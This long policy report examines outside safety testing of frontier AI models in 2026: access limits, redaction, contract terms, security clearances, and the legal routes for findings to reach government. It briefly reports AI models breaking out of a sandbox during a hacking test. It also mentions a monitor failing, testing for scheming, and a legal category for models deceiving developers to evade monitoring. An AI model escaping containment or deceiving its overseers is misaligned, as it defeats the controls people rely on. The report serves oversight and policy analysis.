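OpenAI can also affect Apollo's conclusions by limiting the evidence it sees. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A careless reader could then take "we found no evidence of subversion" as good news when Apollo hadn't seen enough to tell.

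Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". The right matters because readers can infer that redactions were probably minor if a laboratory doesn't complain about them, but only if it was free to complain. CNA reported that in an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

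### Why it matters who talks to the testers

Employees know things that a company's documents may leave out, such as what went wrong and which questions nobody has asked. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Von Arx also thought only two of the four assessors would really be able to talk to staff.

Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from such conversations. Suppose an engineer whom OpenAI has approved as a contact mentions to Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

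The attestation rule has some justification, because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip. Apollo must also involve the company before having a real conversation with an employee who isn't an approved contact, which is harder to defend. An engineer with something embarrassing to report would have to do it with the company's knowledge, and may keep quiet instead.

That fear became more concrete in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three people. According to thezvi, all three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, attributed their firing to how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

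Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni also described watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Sam Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. All three researchers later criticised the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

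The two accounts of the dismissals are compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the three employees were careless with secrets or OpenAI's rule was too broad. The effect on their colleagues may be similar either way, unless OpenAI tells staff exactly what they may discuss with evaluators and promises not to punish them for it.

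### The dispute over effective altruism

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testers too close to the companies they assess. Critics have also criticized people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members think AI could threaten human survival.

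Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Redwood Research have received grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. There are personal ties too. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

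METR replied that it takes no funding from leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that people who have worked for developers are well placed to test models. Overlapping roles are also common outside effective altruism. In 2024 OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, to chair its Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan ranks OpenAI's models against those of rival developers.

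The criticism combines two worries. Friendship with developers might make a tester lenient, but a belief that AI could kill everyone would more likely make the same tester alarmist. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. METR's timing argument rebuts the narrow charge about the investigation, but it doesn't settle what METR should do about its current work at OpenAI. The obvious step would be to keep the investigator off that work, or at least to disclose the relationship in the report.

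A shared outlook could also affect which questions testers ask. People who worry about AI takeover may look hard for scheming and pay less attention to problems such as an assistant that leaks customers' emails. The November agreements lean towards scheming and alignment, although OpenAI helped choose those subjects.

Bringing in testers from other backgrounds would help. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations don't measure how often models write insecure code. But large contractors have business interests too. Accenture, for example, has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. That would avoid the ties to effective altruism, but few companies would want to show a rival their unreleased work.

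### The fear of leaked secrets

Developers similarly worry that independent testers working in their offices could take proprietary information to competitors, according to CNA. METR, for instance, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Even without copying a file, a tester could save a rival months of work by revealing that an expensive training method had failed, and it would be very hard to prove where the rival got the information.

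OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also supplies their devices and workspace. Other visiting researchers have had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These precautions are reasonable, and using OpenAI's devices is only a small inconvenience for the testers. The power to approve staff is riskier, because a developer could use it to keep out a known critic and cite security as the reason.

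Cooling-off periods can protect developers' secrets by stopping a tester from going straight from one developer to its rival. But in a field this small, a long one would be expensive. If Apollo's six people spent four months at OpenAI and then had to wait six months before working at Anthropic, they would need other work in the meantime, and might find it most easily at OpenAI. The laboratory could then become more dependent on one client.

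### What a good contract would contain

A good contract would name the claims under test, leave the methods to the laboratory, and let the testers follow a surprising result beyond the original plan. The testing period should meet the AEF-1 standard's 20 business days where the work needs it, and should start only when the testers have working access. A developer that refuses a request for access should give a reason that the laboratory may publish.

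The contract should list narrow grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. "Non-public information" is too broad a ground. The developer should have a fixed time to review a draft, perhaps ten business days, after which the laboratory may publish. Someone who works for neither side should settle disputes, and the public report should mark each redaction.

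Security flaws need a separate clause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That's right for a working jailbreak, provided the delay has a time limit. The 90 days customary for software would be a reasonable start, and the laboratory could disclose the number and severity of unrepaired flaws earlier without explaining how to exploit them. For internal models, a delay would be better than a ban on publishing.

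Any of the developer's employees should be able to speak to the testers in confidence, and the developer should promise in writing not to retaliate. The laboratory would in turn accept limits on what it could do with trade secrets, and its staff would disclose their shares, close relationships and job offers.

The contract also has to cover early termination, which Transluce's published list of terms doesn't mention. A developer should be able to stop a test at once if it becomes dangerous or a tester leaks secrets, but not because the results are unwelcome. The laboratory should keep any fee it has earned and the right to announce that the work ended early. Otherwise a developer could cancel an assessment a week before the report was due, and the public might never learn what the testers found.

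## Do the testers need security clearances?

Most testers don't need security clearances. A clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information, and a laboratory can attack chatbots and email assistants for years without coming across any. But a few tests depend on government secrets, mainly about nuclear weapons and weaknesses in governments' own networks. Testers need clearances to see these, because a developer can't grant access to them by contract.

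### Which tests involve secrets

If a jailbroken model describes part of a nuclear weapon, the tester can see that the safeguards failed. But how serious the failure is depends on whether the description is accurate, and the people who can judge that work with classified designs. They can't tell the tester which step is wrong, because that would reveal something about the correct one. American law also treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so if the model got the design right, the tester might not be legally allowed to keep the answer.

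Hacking tests can involve secrets when the target is real. UK AISI could describe Zero Energy publicly because the company that owned the network was fictional. But in June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A full public report of that exercise would help attackers break into those systems.

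| Test | Clearance needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in an ordinary product | No | Anyone can see whether the agent forwarded the file |
| Jailbreak of a model's refusals | No | The tester can see whether the model complied |
| Hacking a simulated company network | Usually not | The laboratory knows everything about the network |
| Advice on biological weapons | Sometimes | Much of the science is public, but intelligence on weapons programmes isn't |
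| Hacking a government's classified systems | Yes | Both the target and the findings are secret |
| Accuracy of nuclear weapons advice | Yes | The correct answers are secret |

Testers can often divide the work so that a laboratory without clearances finds the jailbreaks and a cleared expert judges the answers they produce. This split is practical because few people are good at both jailbreaks and weapon design. But the laboratory may never learn what the expert concluded, and then it can't tell which jailbreaks deserve more attention.

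### The nuclear partnership

The best-documented case of classified model testing is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, which began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that this was believed to be the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The NNSA was then testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled months earlier, so at least some of the work came after release.

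The findings were too sensitive for Anthropic to publish. The NNSA instead gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a low enough level of secrecy for Anthropic's team to read, and the team used it to build a classifier.

The two sides then had to check the classifier without letting the NNSA see users' conversations or Anthropic see nuclear secrets. The NNSA supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

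The absence of false alarms in the test is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the true false alarm rate could be nearly 4%. In real conversations, the classifier did raise false alarms when users discussed news from the Middle East. Anthropic caught these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

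Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets (summarised in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*). This is a fair objection to any claim that the classifier prevented a bomb. But a classifier can still detect someone trying to build one, and a capable model might assemble useful advice from public sources. The NNSA's results would help settle how much nuclear knowledge Claude had, but they are secret.

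### How an American tester gets a clearance

Under the US rules for contractors in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an employee can see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they have a need to know that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle a tester to read everything marked Top Secret.

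The usual clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Nuclear work also uses L and Q clearances. Investigators apply one tier of checks for L, Confidential and Secret, and a more demanding one for Q and Top Secret. Access to nuclear design data and some intelligence requires separate permission from the agency that controls them. Candidates complete a long questionnaire and give fingerprints, and some agencies also require a polygraph test.

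An employer may request clearances only for people whose contract work requires them. The rules forbid building up a "cache of cleared employees", so a laboratory can't request clearances for its best testers just in case a classified job comes along.

Foreign citizens can get limited access if they have rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. This access never covers Top Secret information, intelligence or nuclear design data, so a foreign jailbreak expert at a contractor couldn't grade a model's answers on weapon design.

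In Britain, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard is a basic check on identity, work history and criminal record. The main levels above it are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting for regular access to Top Secret material.

### Clearing the laboratory

The laboratory needs its own clearance, usually called a facility clearance, before any of its employees can see classified information. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply for one itself and must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance.

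The process then goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor explains why the laboratory needs classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that the need is real, as DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External* explains.
2. The laboratory shows that it is organised under US law, has premises in the United States and has a record of honest dealing.
3. Its senior manager and two security officers get personal clearances. The security officers must be US citizens.
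4. The government reviews foreign ownership and influence.
5. If the laboratory wants to store classified material, it needs separate approval for its premises.

A developer with a facility clearance could sponsor the laboratory that tests its models if the work required classified access. The laboratory would then depend on the developer for both its clearance and its access to the model.

DCSA won't say how long it takes to get a facility clearance, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers. Adamo Security, a vendor, estimates three to eight months, and sometimes more than a year, in *The process for a cleared company to sponsor a Facility Clearance*. Pre-release tests last days or weeks, so a laboratory would need its clearance long before a particular model arrived. In practice, this would require a standing government contract, and the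 laboratory could lose its clearance soon after that contract ended.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The government considers a company to be under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that might expose secrets or disrupt classified work. Reviewers consider who owns the company, who can appoint its directors, how sensitive the information is, and whether the foreign country has a record of spying on the United States, according to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. A new applicant under foreign influence can't get a clearance until it has dealt with that influence.

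The remedy depends mostly on how much power the foreign owner has. The examples of British and Danish shareholders below come from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Foreign stake | Possible remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A British citizen owns 10% and can't appoint a director | Board resolution | The board certifies that the shareholder won't see classified information |
| A Danish company owns 25% and can appoint a director | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins as an outside director |
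| A foreign owner controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats; Top Secret or nuclear data may need extra approval |
| A foreign owner controls the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three cleared Americans vote the owner's shares; access has no extra limits |

Foreign ownership may soon matter for unclassified work too. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed requiring many contractors on unclassified work to disclose their owners and, where necessary, reduce foreign influence, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). If the rule takes effect, a laboratory that tests a military chatbot for prompt injection might face a review of its ownership even if it handles no classified information.

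### What Irregular would have to change

Suppose the NNSA wanted Irregular to test models on nuclear questions. Irregular's base in Tel Aviv wouldn't qualify, so it would need an American company with American premises. The NNSA could sponsor that company, which would appoint US citizens as security officers and get its senior manager cleared. Reviewers checking the company's record of honest dealing might also ask about the 2026 break-ins and Irregular's refusal to say which other clients they affected.

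Foreign control would be the hardest problem. DLA Piper (2026) explains that, under the Defense Department's proposal, the warning signs include non-American directors or senior managers, foreign investors with significant stakes or rights, and important contracts with foreigners. Venture funding isn't disqualifying by itself, and American investors' shares wouldn't count as foreign. But Irregular would have to disclose who its foreign investors were and which decisions they could block.

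If the Tel Aviv company controlled the American one, a special security agreement would let the parent keep some directors on the American company's board. Access to nuclear design data would probably still need a formal finding, with the Energy Department's agreement, that the access served the national interest. A proxy agreement would avoid that step, but three Americans with no previous connection to Irregular would vote the parent's shares. The parent would keep a say in a few matters, such as a sale or merger, and the American company would have to be able to survive on its own.

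The engineers in Tel Aviv could still write general attack software for their American colleagues, but they couldn't learn how well it worked on classified questions, so they would struggle to improve it. Irregular would in effect be setting up a second laboratory, which is a lot for a firm of about 45 people. Unless the government offered it steady classified work, Irregular would do better to find the jailbreaks and let the NNSA judge the answers.

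### Government testers

Officials from across the government can already test models through CAISI's interagency task force, including in classified settings, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This lets a specialist from a nuclear or intelligence agency judge an answer that CAISI's own staff can't. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for such testing. CAISI hasn't published how many of its evaluations were classified.

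UK AISI recruits some of its staff from British intelligence agencies. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The New York Times found that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of its staff presumably have high clearances, but a background in intelligence doesn't establish what classified material a person can access today.

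### Could federally funded research centres do it?

The United States also has research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed using some of them as assessors under President Trump's June executive order. It named centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT (Lincoln Laboratory) and Carnegie Mellon (the Software Engineering Institute).

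Under the order, the director of the NSA sets the secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch mistakes. The research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. Those contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers' fees. The centres would assess the models, but cleared officials would still make the final decision.

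This is a sensible way to get classified tests done without clearing a start-up first. Unlike most private laboratories, the centres also don't rely on developers' fees, which is an advantage, though they may still depend on developers' products. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, another government-funded laboratory, before the president in February 2026 ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

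The centres are much less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so it would be a poor choice to check the NSA's judgement. The others also rely on defence money. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers the burden manageable. The proposal concerns capability tests, so someone else would have to look for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

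### What clearances cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring clearances, but a smaller pool of staff may matter more in the long run. UK AISI already struggles to recruit, because most of its staff can earn no more than £145,000 while AI companies offer some of them millions. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American, but a British tester with the same skills couldn't do Top Secret work at an American contractor.

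Testing by cleared staff also depends on one government's goodwill toward the developer. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the company's technology. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The review put the nuclear partnership in doubt for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety. The Mythos exercise that an official described in June suggests that some sensitive work with Anthropic's models went ahead anyway.

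Secrecy also makes findings harder to check. Neither the administration nor the developers have to publish the results of reviews under the June order or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

If the transcript of an attack is classified, a developer's engineers can't replay the attack without clearances, and may not learn enough to repair the flaw. After a year of testing, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) addressed this problem by writing its list of warning signs for Anthropic's uncleared staff. A developer waiting to release a model would need similar information within days.

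### Cleared staff at private laboratories

Very little is public about cleared staff at private laboratories. As of early December 2026, Irregular, Gray Swan, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI had not published how many of their testers held clearances, if any did. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, certainly employs cleared people, but that doesn't show that they test unreleased models for developers. According to mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them*, OpenAI has said that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" in its work for the Pentagon, but those staff work for the developer rather than an independent laboratory.

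US rules forbid a company to advertise its facility clearance, so a laboratory that doesn't mention one may still have it. Job adverts are probably the best public clue, because companies may advertise jobs that require a personal security clearance.

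## How do findings reach government?

When a private laboratory finds a flaw in an unreleased model, it tells the developer. The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union don't oblige it to tell an official as well. Officials may still hear about the flaw, but usually only because their own testers found it, the developer chose to share it, or somebody has already come to harm. These were the main routes in early December 2026:

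| Route | Who tells whom | What they must report | When | Laboratory's own duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI's testers find flaws themselves | Nothing that the public terms specify | Before or after release | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer gives federal agencies the model | Nothing; access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it | None |
| White House accord | Auditor tells the developer's board | Whether internal controls work | No date | To the board only |
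| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer tells the state's financial regulator | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer tells the EU AI Office | Serious incidents, plus a report on each model | 2 to 15 days for incidents; around release for the model report | None |
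| Direct disclosure | Developer tells whichever officials it chooses | Nothing | Whenever it likes | None |

### Flaws that government testers find themselves

Some findings originate inside the government, because CAISI tests models itself. Under agreements it announced on 5 May 2026, it can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, so those agencies can learn of a flaw quickly.

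CAISI can't test everything on $10 million a year, so what developers tell it also matters. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, but its announcement doesn't mention any duty to pass on flaws that other people find. Private laboratories aren't parties to the agreements and have no duty to report to CAISI. If a laboratory finds a universal jailbreak in a model that CAISI has no time to examine, CAISI will learn of it only if the developer volunteers the information or the laboratory reports it, which its contract may forbid.

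It is unclear whom the laboratory should call. The Commerce Department has designated CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing. But the president's June 2026 order on advanced models didn't mention CAISI, and the department declined to answer questions about the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was CAISI's director for four days before reportedly being forced out, and by November the centre again had no permanent leader.

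In the Fable 5 episode, a finding reached officials who aren't testers. After they learned of Amazon's jailbreak, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing from a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. CAISI, which is part of the same department, could have tried to reproduce the finding first. A single office for such reports, with staff who can check a jailbreak within a day, might have prevented an 18-day suspension.

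### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gives the government another way to see a model early, if the developer agrees. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that a later version was voluntary but asked for 90 days of access, which the White House cut to 30 before Trump signed.

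The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a framework for developers. Through it, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get it before everyone else. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government might therefore see a model considerably earlier than a month before the public does.

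The order mainly covers what models can do, and its classified benchmark measures their hacking ability. A model could go through this process without anyone checking whether a simple jailbreak would give a criminal the same abilities. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nothing obliges them to report a flaw they find. The order gives private laboratories no duties.

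Other details of the framework come from people who attended briefings in August. It covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials hadn't clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several agencies would share the review, in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Axios also reported limits on employees' access to models under review, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that's right, the framework would address a gap, since an unreleased internal model did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach.

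Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes the tests more realistic. However, a developer that learns of a flaw so late has time to adjust a classifier but probably not to retrain the model. The framework's omission of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder to justify on security grounds. Early findings matter most for these models, because a developer can repair a closed model after release but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

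The order also set up a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of vulnerabilities, confirms them and coordinates the patches. This could help laboratories because capability tests sometimes involve real programs, and a model may find a real flaw in one. The laboratory may share that flaw but doesn't have to. A jailbreak doesn't fit the order's description of the clearinghouse, which refers to software vulnerabilities.

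According to Protect Democracy, GOLD EAGLE relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let those protections lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed them twice for limited periods. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to share less whenever the protections are about to expire.

### The lawsuit over the framework

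The White House gave details of the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments outside the process have to guess how it works, which is awkward for Britain because its institute tests many of the same models.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the programme. It sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It said it wasn't seeking the classified benchmark. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the order's text, which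 rules out mandatory licensing. But a developer that remembers the 90-minute directive may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

In mid-September the two sides narrowed the request. The government nevertheless refused to release the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

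| Records | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

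The national security exemption covers only properly classified records. But in August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters that unclassified documents weren't necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. Either the official was wrong or the government later classified some of the framework, which American rules allow in certain circumstances.

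Despite the refusal, the index shows that the first message naming trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework itself, so the government was already helping to decide who got early access while it was still writing the rules. The government also says it drew the list of partners from developers' confidential customer lists. Most partners are therefore presumably customers, and the framework may do little to get independent laboratories early access. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

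### The accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, relies on auditors instead of government testers. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

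As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord makes the board committee responsible for receiving the auditors' reports and seeing that the company fixes any problems. That wording doesn't mention sending anything to the government or the public. An auditor that found a serious flaw in a company's safeguards would therefore meet the accord's terms by reporting it only to the committee.

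According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, the accord also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors, what standards they apply or what happens to a company that breaks its promise. The companies and the administration's AI task force set dates at their meeting on 3 December but didn't settle these questions. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

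Even the auditor's job is vague. The accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work as intended, while the December statement reported by Reuters says an auditor will "monitor model safety". An accountant could check whether staff followed the company's procedures, but testing whether the safeguards stop a skilled attacker requires people who can attack them. A company could hire either kind of auditor and say it had met its commitment.

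The administration has mixed views on outside testers. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience", and that some of the likely auditors have already met CAISI. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. That would be a large improvement if officials could question the auditors and read their full reports, but as of early December it was only an idea.

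The task force may also recommend legally requiring developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its charter covers this question, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's report is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. A requirement to report bypass attempts would need careful drafting. Competitors in Gray Swan's contest alone made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and reporting every attempt would make the few important ones hard to find.

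### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

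- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
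- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

If a laboratory finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, and the developer fixes it two weeks before release, the developer doesn't have to report it, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived anyone. Most of the summer's break-ins probably fall outside the law too, since they caused no known deaths or injuries. The Hugging Face breach is less clear. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox during a hacking test that wasn't meant to provoke deception of OpenAI, but lawyers could dispute whether exploiting an unknown software flaw is a deceptive technique.

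Other parts of SB 53 could bring an earlier finding to the state's attention. Large developers must periodically send the same office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Members of the public, who would include a laboratory's staff, can also report critical safety incidents. But the law's whistleblower protections apply to certain employees of the developer, so a tester at an outside firm can't rely on them.

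New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, after amendments, defines an incident much as California does. A flaw that the developer repairs before release would therefore not have to be reported there either. The reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Virginia's AI Task Force will ask companies for the confidential briefings and reports they give to New York and the European AI Office, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), though the companies can presumably refuse.

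Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the requirement as the first by a state. A yearly audit could reveal that a company handles findings badly, but it is too slow to alert anyone to a particular jailbreak, since a developer may release several models between audits.

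The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The definition depends on harm that has happened, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it:

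| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment | 15 days |

A repaired jailbreak isn't a serious incident under these rules either. But signatories also send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, normally by the time they release it. The report covers safety test results and the limits of the safeguards, and it should include outside evaluators' reports if they exist and confidentiality agreements allow it. So the Code is the best existing way officials might learn about a flaw that never reached the public. This route still depends on the developer, which writes the report and negotiated any confidentiality agreement.

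Legislators had good reason not to demand a report on every repaired flaw. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports about its biological safeguards alone, and few emergency offices could make use of them. A narrower duty to report any universal jailbreak that gave expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon would be worthwhile. Developers could report within 30 days of repairing the jailbreak and leave out the working prompt. Officials would then learn which defences keep failing and could ask about them when the next model arrives.

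Regulators can also demand information after something has gone wrong. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the FTC plans to issue legal demands for information and compel testimony from METR as well as from the developers. Unlike the other routes, this one would compel a private laboratory to give information to the government. It may also make some laboratories more careful about what they write down.

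### When developers tell officials directly

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about weaknesses their models had found in encryption. These findings resemble the results of a capability test, except that the target was mathematics that much of the world relies on to protect its secrets. A jailbreak tester wouldn't have been looking for them, because they weren't flaws in the models.

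On 30 November Anthropic published some of its work as four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack doesn't break the American standards but expects the attack to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

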